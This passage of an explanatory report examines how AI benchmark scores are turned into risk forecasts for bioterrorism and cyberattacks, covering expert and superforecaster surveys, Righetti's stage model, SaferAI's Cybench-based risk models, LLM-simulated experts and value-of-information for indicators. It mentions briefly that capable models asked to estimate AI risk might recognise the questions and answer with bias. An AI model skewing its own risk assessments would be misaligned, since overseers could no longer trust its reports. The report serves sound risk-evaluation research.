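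The questions are hard even for specialists. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their declared areas of expertise, according to TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the virologists' average, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. Both models still got more than half of the questions wrong.

These scores compare models with individual virologists, a lower standard than the best of five teams. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio ran a separate study to establish the teams' scores, and that study showed that LLMs had already met the condition. TIME correctly concluded that AI could now do what the forecasters had been asked about, but it cited only the comparison with individual virologists, which was not enough to support that conclusion.

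The 1.5% forecast doesn't automatically apply if a developer reports that a model "beats virologists" on a text-only version of the test, because the forecasters may have had the full test in mind. Of the 279 questions, 172 require interpreting images. Beam's developers left those out and tested their model on the remaining 107, on which experts scored 21.1%. They warn that their results should not be read as performance on the whole test.

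Anthropic reports that its Claude models have also improved on the test, and that models exceed experts on several molecular biology benchmarks. It still calls for evaluations with real people under conditions close to the feared scenario. One step toward this is to have novices use a model on tasks they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that LLMs can help people with limited bioscience training match or exceed experts on such tasks. Forecasters in early 2025 had neither this result nor that of Active Site's trial, so they had to guess how well a high test score would predict success in the laboratory.

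### A result that came early

o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, though most respondents had not expected any model to do so until after 2030. Donoughe was testing models while the forecasters were still answering, and they didn't know. The institute thinks it likely that LLMs had by then met a second condition too, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

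TIME combined the two findings and reported that human-caused pandemics could now be five times more likely than a year before. This misreads the 0.3% baseline as an estimate of the risk in 2024. Both the 0.3% and the 1.5% are estimates of the risk in 2028, made by the same people at the same time, and the 0.3% already includes some chance that a model would pass.

If these forecasters meant what they said and nothing else had changed, they should have moved close to 1.5% on hearing the news. But their mistake about timing makes it harder to know what they had in mind. Someone who thinks a capability is more than five years away may picture a 2030s model that is also better than o3 at everything else, in which case their 1.5% would be too high for o3.

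The error could equally mean that the baseline was too low. People who underestimated what models could do on the virology test may also have underestimated how much models could already help attackers. In that case the true risk in 2028 was already above 0.3%, and a pass should have raised it by a smaller factor. Nothing in the study shows which explanation is right. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, drew a more cautious conclusion than the headline, telling TIME that near-term AI capabilities "could meaningfully increase the risk" of a human-caused epidemic. The agreement between the experts and the superforecasters supports his conclusion much more strongly than it supports the 1.5% figure.

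### What difference safeguards make

In the study's other main result, the median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when a package of precautions was added to the scenario in which AI has enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The package also brought the forecast risk close to the baseline in a scenario where AI has enabled 10% of non-experts to do so.

The package required frontier models to be protected against jailbreaking and to be proprietary, meaning that developers keep the weights private. It also required major economies to make companies that produce synthetic DNA and RNA screen the genetic sequences customers send in. TIME reported that the law did not require this screening when the study appeared.

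Some summaries of the 0.4% result leave out the rule about weights. The rule matters because anyone can download a model with published weights and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. The experts' 0.4% estimate therefore applies only if every leading developer and several governments act, not if a single company adds better filters to its own product.

The same capability thus has a relative risk of about 4.2 without the package and 1.3 with it. The increase over the baseline falls from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points. The experts' estimates of how much this capability would raise the risk depend at least as much on what they assume about safeguards as on the capability itself.

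This also affects questions in which nobody mentions safeguards. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 0.4% with the package and 2.1% without it, and thinks there is an even chance that governments and developers will adopt it. The forecaster's answer would be

0.5 × 0.4% + 0.5 × 2.1% = 1.25%

A second forecaster might be certain that nobody will adopt the package and put the risk without it at 1.25%. Both give the same answer, but the first thinks the unprotected capability is much more dangerous. If a new law on screening passed, the first forecaster's estimate should fall, partly because the outcome they feared most would be less likely, while the second would have to accept that their political prediction was wrong.

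Screening orders for synthetic DNA would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so the safeguard package should lower the baseline risk. The return to almost 0.3% therefore doesn't show that the experts thought safeguards would cancel nearly all of AI's effect. If the package lowered the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, the capability would still double the risk with the package in place, from 0.2% to 0.4%. Separating the two effects requires a fourth estimate, the risk with the safeguards but without the new capability.

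Experts put the risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if a model matched virologists on a written test, but in the other part of the study they put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. The second condition is far more alarming because it assumes that people have succeeded at the laboratory work, which the first leaves open. The small difference may be due to chance in a group of 46, but one would expect the second figure to be much higher.

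Forecasters may have raised their estimates partly because they saw a pass on the virology test in early 2026 as a sign of very fast progress, and added the dangers of everything else that such progress would bring. Or they may not have distinguished much between one alarming capability and another, and raised their estimates to between 1% and 2% whenever a question described a model as good at dangerous biology. Several capabilities had the same median, which fits this second explanation, but the evidence is weak because people who estimate small risks tend to choose round numbers. If either explanation is right, the 1.5% reflects the virology test itself less than the study's headline suggests.

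### Building the risk up from its parts

Luca Righetti, of the nonprofit GovAI, estimated a similar shift by a different method. Instead of asking for the risk of an epidemic in one step, he divided an attack into stages in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* and estimated each stage from historical cases, comparisons with other fields, interviews and survey forecasts. His model covers attackers working alone or in groups of up to five, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It has six parameters:

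- how many people there are of a given type
- what share of them could synthesise a virus in a laboratory
- what share would be caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people an epidemic would kill

He applies the first four to three groups: biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and others. The condition is the one described earlier, in which AI enables an additional 10% of these graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and also helps to produce satisfactory attack plans. The central values that change are these:

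| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus: baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share able to make a virus: with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, per million able: baseline | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Would try each year, per million able: with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

In the baseline, 1% of the 20 million science graduates, or 200,000 people, could make a virus. At 0.03 attempts a year per million able people, they would make 0.006 attempts a year, or about one every 170 years. With AI, 2.2 million graduates could make one, and each would be twice as likely to try. They would make 0.13 attempts a year, or about one every eight years, which is 22 times the baseline rate. Attempts by biologists, many of whom could already make a virus, would only double. Biologists would make just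 over half of all attempts without AI, but graduates would make about 70% with it.

Righetti then allows for attackers who are caught or stopped and gives each remaining attack about a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic. He assumes that AI changes neither the share of attackers stopped nor the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. If AI's help with planning let more attackers escape detection, the increase in risk would be larger. He puts the yearly probability of an epidemic at 0.15% in the baseline and about 1.0% with AI, absent further mitigations. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These estimates come from simulations over a range of values for the uncertain parameters, so multiplying the central values won't reproduce them exactly.

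To convert the test result into a risk, Righetti's model needs three assumptions that go beyond the test. A trial with science graduates could show that 10% more of them succeed, but not that the share of biologists who are able would double at the same time, that the share among everyone else would rise tenfold, or that the newly able would be more inclined to attack.

He multiplies the stages because the experts he interviewed saw the defences against an attack as layers, each with holes. No single obstacle stops every attempt today, and removing one wouldn't make an attack certain, but removing two at once can raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. When he adds a third capability, helping attackers identify viruses that could cause an epidemic, expected deaths rise to 50,000 a year.

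Righetti's estimates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and 0.15% to 13% with AI. The overlap doesn't mean that AI might make no difference, because much of the uncertainty comes from factors that affect both scenarios, such as how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic. If that chance is 40% instead of 20%, both probabilities double and the relative risk stays the same. The sevenfold increase is therefore probably more reliable than either the 0.15% estimate without AI or the 1.0% estimate with it. But a decision-maker who has to compare the risk with a fixed limit needs the probabilities themselves.

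GovAI has published two versions of the headline result. In the full report, Righetti estimates a rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, while the median estimates of the six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. GovAI's web summary gives 0.1% to 0.6% as Righetti's own conclusion and equates the rise to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That death figure matches neither the reviewers' medians, which rise by 6,000 (from 2,000 to 8,000), nor Righetti's estimate, which rises by 12,000. The summary therefore more likely reflects a different version of his estimates than a mix-up with the reviewers' figures, but it isn't clear which version is current. The full report is the better one to cite because it lists the assumptions behind its figures. The relative risk is about 7 in the full report and 6 in the summary, so the choice matters little unless someone needs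 the exact probabilities.

### Whether the two estimates confirm each other

The results of the two methods look alike:

| Source | Assumed capability | Baseline | Conditional forecast | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Model matches best virology team | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |
| Same | Half of non-experts can synthesise influenza | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| Same | As above, with safeguards and screening | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.3 |
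| Righetti | 10 points more science graduates can synthesise a virus, plus help with attack plans | 0.15% | 1.0% | 7 |
| His reviewers | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 |

Righetti's estimates are lower than the institute's, as expected given that he leaves out states, larger groups and accidents. His baseline is half of the panel's, and his increase is about 0.85 percentage points, compared with the panel's 1.2. The two sets of estimates are compatible if the attackers he considers account for half of today's risk and most of the increase. He also counts epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths, but this makes little difference because his 90% range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million, so only about one in twenty of his epidemics would be too small for the institute's question.

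The stage-by-stage calculation could have disagreed with the panel, because people who use similar models can still reach very different conclusions. Righetti gives the example of two researchers, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who did so on nuclear terrorism. A calculated risk a hundred times smaller than the panel's would have been a good reason to doubt the panel. The calculation also makes the panel's figures easier to examine, because it shows one set of assumptions about attackers that would lead to numbers of that size.

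The two estimates, however, are not independent evidence. Righetti is the second author of the institute's study. In his own report, he thanks four of his coauthors on that study, including Williams, and thanks the institute for helping to run a forecasting survey. Survey forecasts were among the evidence for his model. His eleven reviewers' estimates don't settle the matter either, because they gave them while reviewing his work, and people tend to give answers close to figures they have just read. If everyone involved overestimates how often people would try to start an epidemic, both estimates will be too high. A model built by outside researchers who hadn't seen any of these numbers would be a stronger check.

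Such researchers might well disagree about motives. Righetti describes technical difficulty as the most common explanation for why this kind of terrorism hasn't happened, and as part of the reason that people rarely attempt it. On that view, making the work easier should lead to many more attempts. But if such terrorism hasn't happened mainly because hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic, millions of newly able people might add very little risk. His parameters are a compromise, in which AI doubles the share of able graduates who try but leaves them five times less likely to try than able biologists. With the same AI model and test score, the graduates would make 0.66 attempts a year instead of 0.13 if they were as willing as the biologists, and 0.07 if AI gave them the ability without making them any more willing.

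## Turning test scores into attack probabilities in cybersecurity

Righetti's model of bioterrorism divides an attack into stages, and he estimated AI's effect on each one himself. For cyberattacks, SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, asks experts to estimate these effects. It shows them a benchmark result and asks how likely attackers would be to complete one step of an attack using a model that could achieve that result. An analyst then combines the answer with figures for the other steps to estimate the damage per year. This lets a malware specialist answer a question about malware without having to estimate how many criminal groups exist or how much a victim loses.

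### The Cybench workshop

SaferAI first tried this in a two-hour online workshop, which Murray and colleagues described in March 2025. In the workshop's scenario, a criminal group attacks a large American company. The organisers split the scenario into six parts: the number of such groups, how often each one attacks, three steps an attack must get through, and the damage if it succeeds. The experts dealt only with the middle step, developing and deploying malware. The organisers chose it because it depends on coding skill, which several benchmarks measure.

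The organisers picked five of the 40 tasks in the Cybench benchmark. These had taken the fastest human team 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest the attackers' LLM could solve, and estimated the probability that the group would succeed in creating its malware. The hardest task a model solves can represent its whole score because models rarely solve a task while failing those that took humans less time. The organisers told the experts to assume a 25% probability of success without an LLM, which professional forecasters had estimated for another study.

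Each task took a quarter of an hour. The experts read a description and wrote down a first estimate, discussed the estimates in one of two groups for five minutes, and then revised them. Nine experts attended, but two left after the first hour. Seven answered every question, and the organisers discarded the answers of two of these, who had misread it. That leaves seven people's estimates for the first two tasks and five people's for the rest. Averaging the revised estimates gives these figures:

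| Hardest task the LLM can solve (fastest human time) | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the result as a 30–35% chance of success with the models of early 2025, and 40–65% with a model that saturates Cybench (solves practically all of it). The five experts' final answers for the hardest task were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, all outside the 40–65% range. That range describes the uncertainty in an average of two opposed opinions, not a shared belief that the answer lay between 40% and 65%. The average would also have been lower if Group B had ended with three members and Group A with two.

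The 25% baseline is the probability with no LLM at all, whereas a baseline forecast usually includes whatever AI attackers already have or will probably get. The average of 58% for the hardest task is a relative risk of 2.3 compared with that baseline, and about 1.8 compared with the 30–35% that the experts gave for existing models. The second ratio is closer to what a developer would want to know about its next model.

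### Why the groups disagreed

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve the harder tasks would help them a great deal. Group B doubted that solving the tasks would help much with developing real malware, because its members saw the tasks as isolated puzzles, while real malware development means handling many connected problems at once. They also thought that using an LLM effectively is a rare skill. Unskilled criminals may be the least likely to have that skill, so the groups drew opposite conclusions about how much a model would help them.

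Murray and colleagues point out that more capture-the-flag tasks wouldn't settle this, and they recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift studies. In biology, the results of Active Site's trial were far less alarming than those of the written tests. Cybersecurity may be different because a model can carry out much of the work itself, but Group B's doubts are reasonable until someone runs such a study there.

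The discussions probably widened the gap. One member of Group B gave 75% for the easiest task and cut it to 30% after five minutes of discussion. Another wrote, on reaching the last task, that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard the task was and more about whether it resembled a real network. But after only one short discussion, the groups' first estimates for the second task already averaged 43% and 27%, so Group B may have happened to contain more sceptics. The organisers had put people from the same organisation into different groups, so differences between employers are unlikely to explain the gap, but with so few people, chance could.

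The order of the tasks may also have pushed the estimates up. Each task was harder than the last, and some participants said they felt inclined to raise their answer every time. This is a bigger problem for Group B, whose average rose by only 11 points from the first task to the last. Adding two or three points per task out of habit could produce that rise. In Group A, two of the three members who stayed to the end lowered their estimates at the third task, so they weren't raising them automatically. Random ordering would have made the effect easier to detect.

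Experts also asked what defences the company had, how good the criminals were at using LLMs and how long the criminals had to finish the malware. Some wondered whether solving time was a fair measure of difficulty, since a task can take hours just because it is tedious or depends on obscure knowledge. They suspected this of the 123-minute task, which may be why Group A's estimate fell at that task.

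### When models reach the top of the scale

The 30–35% estimate applied to models that reliably solved tasks of up to about half an hour, and the best models can now solve longer ones. In 2025, SaferAI still considered Cybench hard enough for its next round of work, which only accepted benchmarks on which the best models scored well below the maximum. But scores on capture-the-flag tests were rising quickly that year, as OpenAI's results showed. By late 2026, it is safer to assume that a leading model scores at or near the maximum on Cybench than to apply the workshop's figure for "current" models.

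The mapping gives the same probability to every model that solves all 40 Cybench tasks, however much the models differ, and that probability may be too low. The experts imagined a model that could barely manage the 330-minute task and would fail at anything harder. They never considered the benchmark's longest task, which took the fastest humans about 24 hours. A model that solves every task has no known limit and could be much more useful to an attacker than the one they imagined. On Group A's view, 72% is therefore a minimum for such a model. On Group B's view, this hardly matters, because even a perfect score would provide little evidence about real malware.

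### From one step to a year's damage

To see how an answer about one step turns into a forecast of harm, take some invented figures. Criminal groups make 50 attempts a year. Each attempt has to get through three steps with probabilities of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, and a successful attack does $10 million of damage. The expected yearly damage is

50 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.3 × $10 million = $7.5 million

If an LLM raises the middle probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the damage doubles to $15 million. Doubling any other factor would have the same effect, because the model multiplies its factors. Help with the middle step alone can at most quadruple the damage, since a probability can't exceed 1, but the number of attempts has no such limit.

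With the workshop's figures for the hardest task, Group B's 38% implies damage of $11.4 million a year and Group A's 72% implies $21.6 million. Reporting only the average would hide that the extra damage is $3.9 million by Group B's estimate and $14.1 million by Group A's.

Expected damage and the probability of harm don't rise at the same rate. In the first calculation, each attempt has a 1.5% chance of success. If the year's 50 attempts are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − 0.985⁵⁰, or 53%. Doubling the probability of the middle step raises this to 78%. Expected damage doubles, but the relative risk of at least one successful attack is only about 1.5, because some of the extra successful attacks come in years that would have had one anyway. For very rare harms, the relative risk and the ratio of expected damage are almost the same.

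A new capability also has less effect when attackers have other ways to complete the same step. Suppose they can try two independent methods, with success chances of 0.3 and 0.4. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. If an LLM doubles the first chance to 0.6, the total rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76, an increase of only about a third. So even if an expert is right that AI doubles the success rate of one method, the success rate of the whole step may rise by much less.

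### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying average probabilities underestimates the number of successful attacks if the same attackers tend to succeed at every step. Suppose half of the 50 attempts come from skilled groups, with chances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at the three steps, and the other half come from groups with no chance at any step. The averages are still 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, but the skilled groups would carry out 25 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3 successful attacks a year, four times the 0.75 in the first calculation.

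An expert can avoid this error by considering only the attackers who have got through the earlier steps. In this example, they are all skilled, so the right answers are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and 50 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 gives 3 again. The Cybench workshop told experts to assume that the earlier steps had succeeded. But it also gave them a baseline of 25%, and the multiplication only works if the forecasters who produced that figure were considering the same selected attackers.

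A model's abilities are connected too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, says that most current risk models assume independent parameters and that this is "rarely justified". An LLM that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. If a pass on the benchmark means the LLM doubles all three step probabilities in the original example, the damage rises eightfold, to $60 million. Changing only the middle step estimates the causal effect of that one skill, but it would be a misleading forecast of what will happen after a pass.

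The number of attempts may also depend on the chance of success. If attacks succeed twice as often, they become more profitable and should attract more criminals, which SaferAI's method doesn't capture. Defenders counter this by spending more on security when losses mount, and the easiest targets may already have been hit. A fixed set of numbers for a whole year leaves out these effects. Jackson and colleagues note that modelling such connections soon takes much more work as parameters are added, because five parameters have 10 possible pairwise correlations and ten have 45. Estimating these from very little data could easily add more error than it removes.

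### SaferAI's later method

Murray and colleagues published a fuller version of the method in December 2025. The first step is to choose which attacks to model. Combining standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gives 560 possibilities, so SaferAI narrows them down to a few representative scenarios. It then splits each scenario into parameters and estimates their values without AI, using incident reports, historical frequencies and expert advice. As a check, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person in one field who was looking for mistakes.

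The new question to experts removes one of the workshop's ambiguities by specifying that a model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than 90% of the time, and that it mostly fails at anything harder. Experts also consider what else such a model could probably do, which partly addresses the problem of connected abilities. For each parameter, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them, at about five levels of difficulty. This produces a risk curve for each step. SaferAI doesn't ask about steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time, since AI could hardly improve them. It hopes that regulators could eventually use the combined results to set thresholds.

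To combine the answers, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges and calculates the damage. It repeats this many times, and the spread of results shows how uncertain the total is. Using the same expert for the whole draw matters because someone who expects AI to help a lot with one step will often expect the same of the next. Suppose one expert gives 0.2 for each of two steps and another gives 0.6. Their products are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. Averaging before multiplying would give 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and would hide how much the experts disagreed.

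Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges cover uncertainty about a typical attack's damage and leave out rare, extreme attacks, so the method probably understates the risk where a few disasters cause most of the losses. They also discuss how finely to divide an attack into steps. Narrow questions are easier to answer and show where the risk comes from, but experts answering them can leave out routes they would have included in a broader judgement. If experts imagine different mechanisms at different steps, the product of their estimates may not describe any attack that could happen.

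This is a good reason to ask experts for the total as well. If the steps imply $15 million of damage and the same experts expect a total of $60 million, they may have thought of connections that the model lacks, or they may be overestimating the total. The analyst can't tell from the comparison which explanation is right, but can see that the gap needs explaining.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

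*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, with attackers who ranged from amateurs to states. It used Cybench and BountyBench, a benchmark made from real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher if attackers used the best AI available at the time than if they used none. In the models' estimates, it was significantly higher still if the AI could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. More attackers, more attempts, better chances of success and greater damage per attack all contributed to the increase in different scenarios, and none was the main source overall.

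Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine scenarios, which involved ransomware. Nine cybersecurity specialists gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more when the benchmark task was harder. Both patterns matter for the total. An expert who says that AI will multiply the number of attackers by ten moves the average more than one who raises a probability from 0.4 to 0.6. Harder tasks correspond to more capable models, so the estimates are least certain for the models that policymakers most want to know about.

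Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers so that critics could dispute specific ones, which seems the right use for now.

### Language models as simulated experts

One risk model can take human experts up to a month of part-time work. SaferAI therefore had an LLM play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and averaged their answers. This made it practical to build nine models, but most of the estimates of how much AI helps attackers came from the LLM, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

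SaferAI gave the simulated experts the same LLMs' results on Cybench and BountyBench, and their uplift estimates from the two benchmarks differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. In the ransomware scenario, their probabilities were close to the human experts', but they predicted less growth in quantities and a lower total risk. The gap between the simulated and human estimates widened as the tasks got harder. The simulated experts also expressed more certainty, particularly about highly capable models, where the human experts were least certain.

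*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports a larger test. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's nine-model study. In the Delphi method, experts estimate separately, see one another's reasons and revise. Lorenz and Fritz first asked experts simulated by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 to predict an AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark from the scores of other systems. Across three benchmarks, the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and missed them by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Simply predicting the average of the other systems' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

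When the researchers hid the names of the systems and the benchmarks, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Lorenz and Fritz take this as a sign that the simulated experts use relevant evidence. It also shows that the task mostly required knowing which AI systems are better than others. An LLM could do this well without knowing how much a high-scoring system would help a criminal, which is the question the human experts disagreed on.

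Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the original Cybench workshop. On average, GPT-5.1's estimates were 5.0 points away from Group A's, and Claude Opus 4.1's were 12.8 points away. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points. GPT-5.1's estimates were thus closer to Group A's than the two groups' were to each other, but they must have been at least 11.6 points away from Group B's, and nobody has resolved which group was right. In SaferAI's ransomware study, by contrast, the simulated experts' responses matched Group B's argument that solving capture-the-flag tasks was unlikely to help attackers much.

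Using five simulated experts adds less variety than the number suggests. In a rerun of the ransomware study, different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After the discussion round, these gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points. A panel from one model resembles one expert answering five times, so close agreement among its members is no reason for confidence. In the benchmark predictions, the true score fell within the simulated experts' plausible ranges in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at disagreement between different models instead.

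In the ransomware rerun, the simulated experts also misunderstood a question. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question was about the payment by victims who pay, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. After the researchers clarified the wording, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median at every level of capability. Testing a question on an LLM first could be an easy way to find such problems before experts spend a month on it. But Lorenz and Fritz looked for the mistake because the answers differed from the human ones. They would have had no reason to look if the misunderstanding had produced a similar number, or if they had had no human answers for comparison.

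Jackson and colleagues, who include SaferAI staff, say it is circular to use AI to estimate the dangers of AI. More capable models might recognise such questions and give biased answers. The more immediate problem is that nobody has shown the estimates to be accurate. Agreement with human experts can't establish accuracy, because the experts disagree with one another and nobody has checked their answers against real attacks either.

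SaferAI has proposed making such checks by publishing predictions before a cybersecurity uplift study reports its results, and by comparing its risk models with the records of firms that track attacks. One of its risk models predicts that when AI saturates BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more ransomware attacks of a certain type, an increase large enough that these firms should notice it. If they see no increase, something in the risk model is wrong. An increase would be harder to interpret, since AI models, attackers and defences would all have changed in the meantime.

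## Conditional trees and the choice of informative tests

The biology and cybersecurity studies started with existing tests and examined how a pass would change the risk. Researchers can also start with the harm and look for the events that would most change forecasts of it. This approach suits harms that may be decades away, where nobody can check the forecast soon and hundreds of earlier events could serve as indicators.

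The usefulness of a test depends on how likely each result is as well as how far it would move the forecast, so choosing the test whose result has the highest relative risk can be a mistake. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a harm at 1% and can follow one of two tests. Test A has a 20% chance of a pass, which would raise the forecast to 3%, while a fail would lower it to 0.5%. Test B has a one in 1,000 chance of a pass, which would raise the forecast to 30%, while a fail would lower it only to 0.97%. Test B will almost certainly leave the forecast nearly unchanged, whereas test A will move it noticeably either way.

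### How to calculate the value of information

Averaging the expected changes can't show that test A is better, because the rises and falls cancel out for every test. The measure has to count a move in either direction as a gain.

McCaslin and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a forecaster moves from probability p to probability q, the divergence is

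D(q‖p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is the nat. Write U for the final outcome and c for the indicator. The value of information (VOI) is the average divergence over the indicator's two possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c)‖P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c)‖P(U))

For test A, P(U) is 1%, P(c) is 20% and P(U|c) is 3%. By the law of total probability, P(U|not c) must be 0.5%. Then

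D(3%‖1%) = 0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.01316

D(0.5%‖1%) = 0.005 × ln 0.5 + 0.995 × ln(0.995/0.99) ≈ 0.00155

VOI ≈ 0.20 × 0.01316 + 0.80 × 0.00155 ≈ 0.0039 nats

This number is hard to interpret by itself, so McCaslin and colleagues compare it with the value of the best possible indicator, which would reveal whether U happens. For a forecaster who gives U a 1% probability, that value is −0.01 × ln 0.01 − 0.99 × ln 0.99, or about 0.056 nats. Test A therefore provides 6.9% of the maximum.

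The percentage also allows a fairer comparison between forecasters with very different baselines. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% has a divergence of 0.0004 nats, much smaller than the 0.0034 nats for a move from 15% to 18%. But the smaller divergence is 4.9% of everything a forecaster at 0.1% could expect to learn, while the larger one is 0.8% of what a forecaster at 15% could expect to learn.

The table adds a test C, which a model will almost certainly pass. The baseline is 1% in every row.

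| | Chance of a pass | Risk after a pass | Risk after a fail | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Test B | 0.1% | 30% | 0.97% | 1.4% |
| Test C | 95% | 1.05% | 0% | 0.9% |

Test C scores badly even though a fail would rule out the harm. The relative risk can't exceed 1 divided by the chance of a pass, so a pass that was already likely can raise the forecast only slightly.

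Multiplying the chance of a pass by the relative risk gives the share of harmful futures in which the model has passed, which is 60% for test A and 3% for test B. A rare result can therefore still be very informative if much of the risk depends on it.

The value of information helps researchers decide which tests to spend time on, but a low value is no reason to ignore a result that does occur. A developer can still promise to halt if a model passes test B, as long as the test is cheap enough to keep running.

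### Looking for indicators by interview

A conditional tree is a diagram that links near-term events to a distant outcome. It starts with a forecaster's baseline probability of that outcome and branches on whether a first indicator occurs. Each branch can split again on a later indicator, and every path ends in a revised probability.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each, to find good indicators for such trees. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They then suggested events that would raise this probability most, choosing only events they considered at least 10% likely. The first round usually covered events by 2030. Interviewees picked the best event, gave their new probability if it happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates.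 The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

The interviewers asked how far each event would move the forecast. Apart from the 10% minimum, they did not ask how likely each event was, and the researchers later wrote that they should have. The researchers also noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, improbable events over more likely, less dramatic ones, much like choosing test B over test A.

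The team turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions, which was too many for anyone to consider carefully, so eight superforecasters spent about a minute answering each one. Five colleagues who knew the experts' views well picked the questions they thought experts would find informative. The researchers used both sets of answers to choose 11 questions for the main survey, including two drawn at random from the low-scoring questions as a check. They added two popular questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

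In the main survey, the same eight superforecasters were asked to spend about 20 minutes on each question and were prompted to revise incoherent answers. Eleven experts also took part, but each answered only three or six questions, and no question had more than six expert answers. Seven of the superforecasters later received a survey with two more of the interview questions and eight more platform questions.

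The one-minute answers were a poor filter for near-term questions. For events by 2030, the correlation between a person's one-minute and main-survey values was 0.03. A question about revenue from deep learning (the technique behind current AI) had a value of zero in every respondent's one-minute answers but came second among the near-term questions in the main survey. The experts' second-best near-term question was one of the two low scorers picked at random. For events after 2030 the correlation was 0.99, though one person's extreme answers in both rounds may have raised it. Screening near-term tests by quick judgement may well discard the most useful ones.

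### Nine times as informative

For the superforecasters, the interview questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular platform questions (p = .025). For questions about later events, the ratio was eleven, but this result could more easily be due to chance (p = .10).

Unsurprisingly, the platform questions did worse, because people write and answer them for their own interest and not as indicators of extinction. The comparison also slightly favored the interview questions, since some were in the survey because these same superforecasters had rated them highly in the one-minute round, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. But the one-minute ratings predicted so little about the near-term questions that this probably didn't matter much. More importantly, the near-term interview questions averaged only 1.2% of the maximum. They are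 better than what was available, but the answer to any one of them would leave almost all of the uncertainty in place.

Capability milestones were among the weakest indicators. Platform questions on LLM chess and AI-made films scored 0.00%, and one on RoboCup, the robot football competition, scored 0.02%. The closest thing to a capability test in the main survey was a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor on whether an AI will pass a Turing test. Superforecasters gave this a 43% chance by 2030 and experts 57%, both close to even odds. The question still scored only 0.27% and 0.15% respectively, because neither group thought a pass would change the risk of extinction much.

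### The weight of a single answer

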